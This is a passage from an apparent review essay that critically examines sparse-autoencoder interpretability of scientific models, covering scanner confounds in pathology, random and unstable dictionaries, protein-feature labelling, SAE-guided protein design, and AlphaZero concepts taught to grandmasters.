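Work on other kinds of scan has mostly measured how much information the features keep. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of two vision models for 909,873 CT and MRI slices. Ten features retained up to 87.8% of the full activations' performance on downstream tasks. A small set of features is easier to inspect, but high performance does not show whether the features reflect anatomy or how the hospital took the scan.

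### Checks for artefacts

A feature that only distinguishes scanners can appear to detect cancer when patients from several hospitals are pooled. Suppose 80 of 100 patients at one hospital have cancer and 20 of 100 at another, and a feature is active on every image from the first hospital's scanner and none from the second's. Over all 200 patients, it is active in 80% of those with cancer and 20% of those without, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Within either hospital the AUROC is 0.50, because the feature has the same value for every patient.

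Researchers can look for such features in several ways, and each has a blind spot.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated cells on the same plate | Differences between plates and batches | Differences within a plate, such as between its edge and centre |
| The same tissue on two scanners | Effects of the scanner | Effects of staining or cutting the tissue |
| Patients from another hospital | Habits of the original hospital | Artefacts that accompany the disease everywhere |
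| Matching or adjusting for age, sex and site | Confounders that somebody recorded | Confounders that nobody recorded |
| Review by a pathologist | Visible artefacts such as ink, folds and blur | Slight shifts in colour or sharpness |

Review by pathologists can also hinder discovery, because an expert can easily reject a real pattern that has no name yet. Kim and colleagues made this review more informative by training a second network to turn activations back into images, which let two pathologists watch the tissue change as a feature got stronger. But the images show what the second network associates with the feature, so they could look like plausible tissue even if the feature also tracks the scanner.

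### A claimed cancer marker

Some lung cancers have mutations in the gene EGFR, which make them treatable with certain drugs, and pathology models can predict these mutations from ordinary slides. Kim and colleagues also found that the two features contributing most to such a prediction marked "hobnail" cells, which bulge into the hollow centre of a gland. They call this a "previously unrecognized biomarker" of EGFR mutations and say that it needs validation in other groups of patients.

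However, pathologists had reported the same link more than ten years earlier. *Relationship between histopathologic characteristics and epidermal growth factor receptor mutation* (2015) examined 72 lung cancers and found that EGFR mutations were associated with hobnail cells, so the feature recovered a published association. The association itself is less certain. *Correlation analysis on epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) mutations and clinicopathological characteristics* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found mutations in 27 of 43 tumours with hobnail cells (63%) and 69 of 96 without them (72%). The difference was in the opposite direction and was not significant (p = 0.28).

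In Kim and colleagues' 530 patients, the two features had correlations of 0.19 and 0.33 with EGFR mutations, so the stronger one accounted for about 11% of the variation. They did not adjust these correlations for smoking, sex, hospital or the tumour's growth pattern. In Wang and colleagues' patients, 83% of tumours with one common growth pattern had a mutation, compared with 43% of those with another, so a feature could predict mutations by detecting the growth pattern. Kim and colleagues also linked the features to gene activity at 7,505 spots of lung tissue, but these spots are far from independent because they came from only two patients.

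*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for how well explanations identify the right tissue pattern. It has seven tasks for which pathologists had already described the relevant patterns. Explanations that attributed a prediction to many concepts did no better than random ones, while sparse explanations recovered much of the known pattern. The method chooses from a fixed list of named concepts instead of learning a dictionary, so it cannot identify unnamed patterns, but the same tasks could be used to test SAEs.

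### Clinical outcomes

Nearly all the results from microscopy, pathology and medical imaging are recoveries, and none is a confirmed finding. Features have predicted outcomes slightly better than some supervised networks, but no study here shows that they predict better than the measurements doctors already use. GeoSAE was compared with a supervised network trained from scratch on the scans, but not with memory tests, hippocampal volume or blood markers. Witte and colleagues compare their relapse predictions only with those from the same pathology model's activations, not with the Gleason grade, the pathologist's standard score for prostate cancer.

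Kim and colleagues also simulated a therapy that gives patients more immune cells by strengthening ten lymphocyte features in the slides of 76 breast cancer patients. A survival model then predicted lower risk. They report a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻³¹, but their test statistic, U = 3,827, corresponds to about 0.0005 for two groups of 76. Either way, like other steering experiments, this one shows how the model responds, not how patients would.

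A more useful test would add a few SAE features to the best available clinical predictor, such as Gleason grade combined with a blood test for prostate cancer. Researchers would then fix the formula and apply it to patients from a hospital that contributed no training data. They would also need to repeat the test with the same number of principal components in place of the SAE features, because PCA nearly matched GeoSAE.

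## Whether features and their descriptions are reliable

A feature can pass every check for confounding by stain, scanner or species and still be an artefact of the SAE. Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same activations can produce a different dictionary. The feature's description usually comes from a language model and may be wrong. To count as evidence about nature, a feature must be more than a product of one training run or of the model that labelled it.

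Researchers disagree about how much this matters for discovery. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that SAE features are not a unique way to divide up a model's activity. They treat a mechanism inside a model as a source of hypotheses about the world, which evidence from outside the model has to confirm. Peng and colleagues argue that an unreliable feature can't corrupt a test done without the SAE. This defence works well for a single hypothesis that is easy to test, but less well when a project publishes thousands of annotations that nobody will check one by one, or when each test takes months in a laboratory.

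### Partly random dictionaries

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first made artificial activations from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them at random strengths. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. One type, JumpReLU, learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

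| SAE type | True features recovered, all equally common | True features recovered, a few common and most rare |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the more realistic case, where most features were rare, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. They could do so because the most common 9% of features in this experiment produced roughly 59% of all activations. Every type except TopK recovered little beyond these common features, which supports the worry that SAEs miss rare traits. But the artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike most biological concepts.

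To study real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. They used three controls:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions stay random, and only the encoder and the offsets learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
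- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when each feature is active stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma. The probing score measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession. The editing score measures whether swapping features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

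| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that the controls score close to the trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability as judged by a language model, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these scores come from different controls, and no single control did this well on every measure. Across three layers in the two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing, 20 of 30 for editing and all 30 for explained variance.

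The soft-frozen control is also less random than it sounds. If a true feature lies at right angles to an entry's starting direction, the entry can move to 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times the true feature. It then still meets the 0.8 limit but has a cosine of 0.6 with the true feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The control's good scores may therefore partly reflect real learning. However, tightening the limit to 0.95, which caps the cosine with the true feature in this example at about 0.31, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

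For protein annotations, the frozen encoder is the most relevant control, because the encoder determines where a feature is active and F1 scores depend on where features are active. About 30% of this control's features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the usual evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs.

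Similar controls on scientific and vision models give mixed results. Korznikov and colleagues compared example images for trained and random SAEs on CLIP, an image model, and found some clearer concepts among the trained features in two of four layers. Benson and colleagues found that, on satellite data, a dictionary with random directions had as many narrow features as a trained one but reconstructed the data much less accurately. In *RumiFold*, only 1.1% of an untrained dictionary's features matched a biological label.

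Simon and Zou's control with a scrambled ESM-2 tested how much the protein model contributes to the matches with Swiss-Prot. It did not test how much those matches also depend on what the SAE learned, which could be measured by training an SAE with a frozen encoder on the intact ESM-2.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values can learn different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that features also change with dictionary size, which led Leask and colleagues to argue in 2025 that features are not canonical units of analysis.

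Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect of the initial weights by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With ten times as much training data, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

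The unstable features were active less often, and deleting them changed GPT-2's predictions much less than deleting stable ones did. When the team repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but a language model could still describe many of the features well. Comparing runs can therefore reveal a problem that automated descriptions don't.

A feature that appears in one SAE but not in another may still represent something real. Suppose a model stores a property as a point in a plane. One SAE learns three dictionary entries in that plane, 120 degrees apart, and can reconstruct any point by combining them with non-negative strengths. A second SAE learns the same three entries rotated by 60 degrees. Both SAEs have found the same plane, but no entry in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any entry in the other, so none would count as a match. Gerasimov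 and colleagues found evidence of this effect in GPT-2, where the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same lower-dimensional region.

Sparse autoencoders may divide a continuous biological property differently from one training run to the next. The nine features behind the Alzheimer's result all correlated with DNA fragment length, and the fragments lay along a curve in order of length. Another run might divide that curve at different lengths, so the association with length could be reproducible even if none of the nine features were.

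### Archetypal SAEs for vision models

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same problem in vision models and proposed a remedy, which is to build dictionary entries from real data. They write the dictionary as

D = WC + Λ.

The matrix C holds 32,000 averages of real activations, which the team calculated with k-means and then kept fixed. Each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to one, so each row of WC is a weighted average of the rows of C. The correction Λ lets the dictionary entries move a limited distance from these weighted averages. The SAE learns W and Λ along with its encoder.

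To measure stability, the team paired the entries from different runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosines. These are the results for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3:

| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| SemiNMF | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Archetypal SAE with correction | 0.93 | 89.3% |

The archetypal SAE is almost as accurate as the TopK SAE and as stable as the older method. Fel and colleagues take a stability of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts survive a new run. But the average would also be 0.5 if every entry had rotated by 60 degrees, so the score cannot show how many concepts survive.

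Some of the improvement may come from how the dictionary is initialized. In the team's published pseudocode, W and Λ start from fixed values, so runs that share the same averages start with the same dictionary. Training an ordinary TopK SAE from those averages would show how much the constraint itself contributes.

Stable features can be consistently wrong, so the team tested whether the method recovered known objects. They made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained SAEs with one dictionary entry per object. On DINOv2, the best entry for each object detected it with an average accuracy of 94% for the archetypal SAE with correction and 81% for the TopK SAE. If the objects are equally common, always answering "absent" would be 80% accurate with a set of 20 and 56% with a set of 9. The archetypal SAE's advantage is therefore substantial, but the team gave each SAE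 the correct number of concepts, which a biologist would not know.

The averages may make rare traits harder to find. K-means places most of its averages where data are plentiful, so a marking on only a few butterflies might contribute to an average without having one of its own. The correction could compensate for this, but the collages do not test whether it does because every object in them is common.

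### Unused entries in biological models

SAE settings that work on a language model can fail on a biological one. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) used the same settings on GPT-2 and AlphaFold3. Almost no dictionary entries were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3.

The main cause is that some of AlphaFold3's activation values are large and nearly the same for every input. If μ is the average activation, an entry's score at the start of training is

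w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

If the first term is −10 and the second never exceeds 4, the score is always negative and the entry never activates. Other entries have a large positive first term and are active on almost everything. On AlphaFold3, subtracting μ from every activation before training cut the share of entries that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. On the protein model ESM3, an SAE trained with this subtraction recovered more biological concepts than one trained without it that had four times as many entries. A concept may therefore be missing from a dictionary because of the preprocessing, even if the model represents it.

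### The Boltz-1 pipeline and its judge

Even a stable feature needs a correct description. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook study features from a middle layer of the protein-structure model Boltz-1 in three stages:

1. They take SAEs that an earlier study trained from three random starting points, and measure each feature's stability as its average cosine with its matches in the other two SAEs.
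2. They show a language model five short stretches of protein, four that activate the feature and one that does not, and ask it to pick the odd one out. A random guess is right 20% of the time, and a feature passes if the model is right at least half the time.
3. They have the language model describe the feature, turn the description into a prediction, and test it against protein databases and predicted structures.

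Of 141 features, 17 passed the odd-one-out test. Seventeen features had a stability of at least 0.5, and nine of these passed. Testing only the stable features would take 1.9 evaluations per interpretable feature instead of 8.3, about 4.4 times fewer (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.5), but it would miss the other eight features that passed. Jedryszek and Crook chose this group of features after an earlier comparison showed no benefit, so the reduction may be smaller elsewhere.

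They then found that the language-model judge responded mostly to which amino acids the feature marked. A simple rule that compared only the marked amino acids picked the odd one out in 36.3% of trials, slightly more often than the language model (34.3%). Sixteen of the 17 features that passed with the language model also passed with this rule. When the odd one out had the same main amino acid as the others, the language model was right only 15% of the time, no better than guessing. The prompt probably contributed to this bias, because its instructions were to consider amino-acid identity first.

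A simple filter was also better than stability at selecting interpretable features. It kept features for which at least half the marked positions were the same amino acid, and it needed only one SAE. Of the 25 features it kept, 14 passed, or one interpretable feature per 1.8 evaluations. But the judge and the filter both favour shared amino-acid identity, so their agreement does not show that the filter finds the most useful biology. Jedryszek and Crook also thought of the filter after seeing the judge's results on these features, so it needs a test on new ones.

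A more serious weakness of the stability filter was that it removed most of the features that marked functional sites. Of the 17 interpretable features, five marked such sites, and the stability filter kept one of them while the amino-acid filter kept four. Three of the five marked zinc binding, one marked other binding or active sites, and one marked a histidine in a motif typical of kinases. Across the layer, the most stable detectors of an amino acid were usually those that marked a large share of its occurrences, and SAEs find such features even in a scrambled ESM-2. Jedryszek and Crook also checked whether the functional-site features lay in shared subspaces, as Gerasimov and colleagues might suggest, but found no evidence that they did. They tested only one way of grouping features, on five examples, one of which had narrowly failed the odd-one-out test.

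### Testing descriptions

The third stage of the pipeline checks each claim in a description separately. One feature was described as "proline at structural boundaries". It did mark prolines, including 86.5% of those in the dataset. But about 29% of the marked prolines were at such boundaries, compared with about 31% of prolines in general, so the boundary claim was wrong. An enrichment test against all amino acids could have missed this, because prolines are common at these boundaries anyway.

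For all 17 features, the description named the right amino acids. Jedryszek and Crook could test what the descriptions said about the amino acids' surroundings for 16 features, and it was correct for 11. The kinase feature did especially well. It detected nine of the 23 copies of its motif and was active on the motif's histidine 114 times as often as on histidines in general. The language model that wrote the descriptions was given some database annotations, but no result changed when Jedryszek and Crook left out the proteins it was shown. Biohub's agent-written descriptions of ESMC features could be split into separate claims in the same way.

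Technical settings can matter as much as the method. Jedryszek and Crook tested the judge on 20 features that clearly detected single amino acids. It picked the odd one out only 17% of the time when limited to 16 tokens of output, but 97% of the time with 512. Without these known examples, they might have concluded that the features had no meaning.

A description based on a feature's strongest examples can also hide what the feature misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each feature in Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts. They also found that features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive on average. Recall measures this weakness for a known protein motif, but a new pattern has no list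 of true examples, so a biologist would need to generate similar sequences or search for related ones.

### Random features in protein design

Changing a feature can test whether its association with a function holds. In *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) tried this with disordered protein regions. They trained a language model called IDiom on 54 million such regions and an SAE on one of the model's layers.

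For each of six cell compartments, such as the nucleolus, researchers selected the 30 features most over-represented in proteins found there. They then trained IDiom with reinforcement learning to write sequences that activated those features. Across these and two other design tasks, the new sequences activated 90% of the target features on average, compared with 24% for ordinary steering.

The control runs repeated the training with random sets of 30 features. The table shows how strongly a separate model, ProtGPS, associated the resulting sequences with the intended compartment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

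| Compartment | IDiom before this training | Random features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Chromosomes | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Nuclear speckles | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Stress granules | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| P-bodies | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear pore | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.84 |

The selected features raised the location prediction for every compartment except P-bodies, while the random features mostly failed to change it. This is good evidence that the choice of features matters. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the sequences activated 69–99% of the selected features but only 55–61% of the random ones. The random results also varied widely. For the nucleolus, they averaged 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.28 across three random sets, so one set probably scored around 0.5.

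A model predicted every location, and ProtGPS was trained on the same proteins that Liu and colleagues used to select the features. They therefore also used a second predictor, DeepLoc, which gave the nucleolus designs a 0.90 probability of being in the nucleus, compared with 0.66 for natural sequences. When they rewarded IDiom for high ProtGPS scores instead of for activating features, the ProtGPS score for the nucleolus reached 1.00, but DeepLoc's probability was only 0.70. The SAE features therefore seem to capture something that both predictors detect, rather than a quirk of ProtGPS.

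Some of the effect comes from amino-acid composition. Shuffling the amino acids in the nucleolus designs lowered their ProtGPS score from 0.99 to 0.50, still well above IDiom's original 0.14. For stress granules, shuffling raised the score from 0.32 to 0.68, so the order that the features produced seems to have made the prediction worse. A stricter control would use random features that favour the same amino acids as the selected ones. The team has not tested any of the designs in cells, which a laboratory could do by attaching each design to a fluorescent protein and seeing which compartment lights up.

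## Whether knowledge can be extracted from models that outperform people

A feature can be stable, correctly described and active in a model's computation, yet represent only what biologists already know. Researchers looking for new knowledge often study models that outperform people at some task. If such a model has learned something that people don't know, its activations might reveal it.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that researchers can extract knowledge from scientific models. These models usually learn from measurements of the physical world, so researchers can check their findings against it. Many also have "narrowly superhuman capabilities", which Goodfire takes as a sign that their internal representations must be fairly sophisticated. The company, which has a commercial interest in interpretability, expects extracting insights from such models to become one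 of the main ways of doing science. Most of these models also can't explain their outputs in words; ESM-2, for example, returns probabilities for amino acids.

### What the argument assumes

Extracting knowledge that people lack requires a model that outperforms them. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, clearly does, and so do the models that predict a protein's structure, since no biologist can work out a fold by reading the sequence. The evidence that other biological models outperform people is weaker. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that biological foundation models still struggle to generalise. A model can also outperform people at a task of little scientific interest. The Euclid image model fills in hidden parts of galaxy images better than astronomers do, but its features mostly tracked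 image artefacts.

Extraction also requires that the model's advantage come from knowledge. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman performance: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. A pocket calculator, for example, outperforms people at multiplication through computing power alone, so it contains no new knowledge to extract.

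A model's knowledge may be real but spread over too many small correlations for anyone to understand. Suppose an outcome depends on many independent signals, each of which has a correlation of r with it. Together, n of them explain n × r² of the variance. A thousand signals with r = 0.03 explain 90%, but the best ten explain less than 1%. A single signal with r = 0.95 also explains about 90%. Two models could therefore predict equally well even though only one has learned something that can be stated in a sentence. Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring how quickly accuracy rises as they add features. Nine features accounted for most of the performance of Goodfire's Alzheimer's classifier, and two were enough to estimate the metallicity of galaxies, so a model's advantage sometimes depends on only a few features. However, both tasks had a single, simple outcome.

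A compact concept may still not match anything people recognise. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers should look for stable representations that affect a model's behaviour but do not fit human categories. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence of such representations in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations. It could also mean that the deeper layers discard information the network no longer needs to choose a move.

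### Concepts from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tested the argument most directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (preprint October 2023, final version 2025). They studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. McGrath and colleagues had already shown in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that many human chess concepts can be read from the network, although it was not trained on human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have.

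They did not use an SAE. They represent a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer, and find it by comparing plans. For a given position, they take the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and another that it explored and rejected. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the two lines, they solve

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

The direction must therefore score the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every move. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. Suppose the margin is 1, and subtracting the rejected line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 1, 0) after one move and (2, −1, 1) after the next. The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first activation, the only one that is higher both times. For plans that prevent something, such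 as the loss of a piece, the team reverses the inequality.

The penalty ‖v‖₁ favours directions with few nonzero entries, much as an SAE's penalty favours few active features. But this problem is convex, so a solver can find the best solution from any starting point, whereas an SAE's dictionary depends on its random initial weights. An SAE describes whatever a layer contains, while this method finds only what separates AlphaZero's preferred plans from worse ones.

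To find advanced concepts, the team used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

- **Teachability:** The team collected positions that exemplify a concept and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
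- **Novelty:** They tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived filtering. The novelty filter is weaker than its name suggests because the team derived the directions from AlphaZero's own games, which makes those games easier to reconstruct from them. Grandmasters may also understand an idea that rarely appears in their games.

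### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each received three or four concepts, without names or descriptions. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
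|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players already knew each element of this plan, but the combination was new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

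Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Given these counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The average gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still fairly good evidence of improvement but much weaker than the published figures imply.

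A more important limitation is that the study had no control group. The grandmasters may have improved because they had learned to expect strange, slow moves from AlphaZero, not because they had learned particular concepts. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge this possibility but argue that grandmasters already look for non-obvious ideas.

In a control experiment, the student network learned more from the concept positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But training on the concept positions also improved it more on random test positions, so they may be better teaching material in general. An equivalent control for humans could have a second group of grandmasters study random AlphaZero positions for the same amount of time. This comparison is also the natural baseline for the whole method, because players were already learning from AlphaZero's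 games without access to its activations.

### Teaching compared with labelling

The usual test of a feature's description is whether it predicts where the feature is active, which may only require recognising a protein family. Teaching the concept to a learner is a harder test, because the learner has to make better decisions in new cases. The learner's score before the lesson shows how much they already knew, which a database match can't show for an unlabelled feature. Teaching also works for concepts that have no name, and a fluent but wrong description doesn't help a concept pass.

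The same design could work in biology. Researchers could show enzyme specialists several proteins in which an unlabelled feature is active, along with the measured effects of mutations, and ask them to predict the effects in new proteins. A control group would study proteins chosen at random. Laboratory measurements would supply the correct answers, so the specialists could not score well by learning the model's mistakes. In chess, AlphaZero supplied both the training examples and the correct answers, which is acceptable only because it is so much stronger than any person.

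Teaching is also an imperfect test, since a lesson may fail because of poor examples or too little time, and a successful lesson doesn't show what the learner has grasped. Schut and colleagues describe the bishop concept only roughly, as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals. They also link it to known concepts, such as gaining space on the board, but these links don't define it.

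### Structure prediction and PairSAE

AlphaFold and the Boltz models take minutes to predict structures that can take months to determine in a laboratory. The models are not explicitly given the laws of physics and chemistry, but they may have learned some of them from examples. Migliorini and colleagues investigated this by applying PairSAE to Boltz-2, which predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together.

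Boltz-2 holds 384 numbers for each position (an amino acid or an atom of the small molecule) and 128 numbers for each pair of positions. PairSAE summarises how each position behaves in the table of pairs with another 128 numbers, then learns 16,384 features from both sets. With hᵢ as the features at position i, it reconstructs the entry for positions i and j as

ẑᵢⱼ = D_row hᵢ + D_col hⱼ + b.

Because this formula adds one contribution from each position, it always gives ẑ₁₂ + ẑ₃₄ = ẑ₁₄ + ẑ₃₂. Suppose position 1 touches 2 and position 3 touches 4, but 1 does not touch 4 and 3 does not touch 2. If contact is 1 and no contact is 0, the left side should be 2 and the right side 0, so no choice of features can reproduce the pattern. PairSAE can represent that a position tends to make contacts, but it cannot in general represent which partner the position touches. Which positions touch is central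 to a predicted structure, and Migliorini and colleagues do not report how much of the pair table their features reconstruct.

The features matched known biology well. At layer 33, 29.1% of annotations had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 when counted by position, compared with 0.8% for the neurons of a 650-million-parameter ESM-2. Both the model and the method differ between these results, so we can't tell how much the SAE contributed. One feature marks the active site of HIV protease, which forms where two copies of the protein meet.

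The team then used the features to explain Boltz-2's predictions of how tightly small molecules bind. They fitted a sparse linear model to 980 complexes and tested it on PoseBusters, a separate benchmark. With 291 features, it explained 53% of the variance in Boltz-2's predictions, down from 82% on the training data. Because the affinities were predicted rather than measured, this doesn't show that the features explain actual binding. The fit also wasn't compared with a simple baseline such as molecule size, which often correlates with predicted binding strength. Needing 291 features to explain about half the variance suggests that much of the prediction is spread across many features, although a better dictionary might need fewer.

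Most of the ten most influential features at each layer were active on the small molecules. Few annotations exist for these molecules, so Migliorini and colleagues left the features unnamed. One feature that accompanied low predicted affinity was active in complexes where Boltz-2 had placed the molecule in an implausible position away from the protein. The feature may therefore indicate a failed structure prediction rather than a chemical reason for weak binding, which could make it useful for filtering results. The team did not test whether changing a feature would change the prediction, and left this to future work.

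None of these features explains a prediction that experts could not explain. The Boltz-1 labelling pipeline, which was also meant to explain "superhuman capabilities", found known motifs but did not show whether the model uses them. Parsan and colleagues intervened on ESMFold, but they changed hydrophobicity, which biochemists understand well.

### The return on research effort

Kendiukhov makes a broader case for biological models in *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*. He thinks improving them is less dangerous than improving general AI systems, and that knowledge extracted from them could help scientists understand how genes, cells and tissues work together. They are also easier to study, because the largest version of Geneformer he examined has 316 million parameters and gene-silencing experiments provide an outside check that language models usually lack.

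His own work on Geneformer shows why that check is useful. Attention weights matched known pairs of transcription factors and their targets most closely around layer 15, and 97% of this signal remained after he controlled for co-expression. But simple properties of single genes predicted the results of gene silencing better than attention did. Without that experimental data, the attention result might have been mistaken for a discovery of regulatory knowledge.

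Kendiukhov also proposes to measure how much science gets back from interpretability. If two teams have the same computing power, working hours and laboratory budget, does the one that interprets a model produce better hypotheses than the one that uses established methods, such as comparing gene activity between groups of cells or ordinary laboratory screening? In the simplest version, a method has a fixed cost F, each laboratory test costs c, and a share p of its hypotheses turn out to be right. A total budget B then yields about

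p × (B − F) / c

confirmed findings. Suppose each test costs $4,000. Training and interpreting an SAE costs $20,000 and gives hypotheses that are right 10% of the time, while a standard analysis costs $2,000 and is right 8% of the time.

| Total budget | Findings with the SAE | Findings with the standard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $1,000,000 | 24.5 | 20.0 |

On the small budget, the SAE's higher success rate barely offsets its fixed cost. Public dictionaries such as Biohub's reduce that cost for everyone else. The count would also have to weight surprising findings more heavily, because otherwise a method that proposed only safe hypotheses would score best.

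In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a related standard, that an insight should lead to a decision people would not otherwise have made. They criticise the field for too rarely comparing its methods with alternatives. They credit the AlphaZero study with specifying an action and demonstrating its value, but list several proposals for verifying scientific models as not yet validated.

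### Agents that state hypotheses in words

Instead of using sparse autoencoder features, a general AI agent could analyse the biological data directly, read the literature and state in words a hypothesis that a laboratory can test. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) advocates a related approach, in which language models teach people the concepts the models have learned. A protein model can't explain its concepts in words, but an agent could study the protein model and report what it finds.

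The 2025 news-headline study that Peng and colleagues cite compared the two routes directly, though not in biology, and SAE features beat a prompted language model. The study did not test an agent that could run its own analyses, so today's agents might well reverse the result. A biological version would give an agent and an SAE team the same data and laboratory budget, and have judges test both sets of hypotheses without knowing their source.

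AI agents and SAEs may complement each other. An agent that relies on the literature will tend to propose ideas close to published ones, while an SAE can reveal a pattern without a prior hypothesis. Biohub already uses agents to describe its SAE features, but a description doesn't guarantee that people will understand a feature. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that AI scientists may produce results that people can't follow, as the best chess engines already do.

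### More general systems

The AlphaZero study is some evidence that experts can learn concepts from a model's activations without anyone naming the concepts first. The method would be difficult to apply to a general system, because AlphaZero has one goal and its search records which plans it selects and which it rejects. A language model performs many tasks, and most of them have no measure of success as clear as winning at chess.

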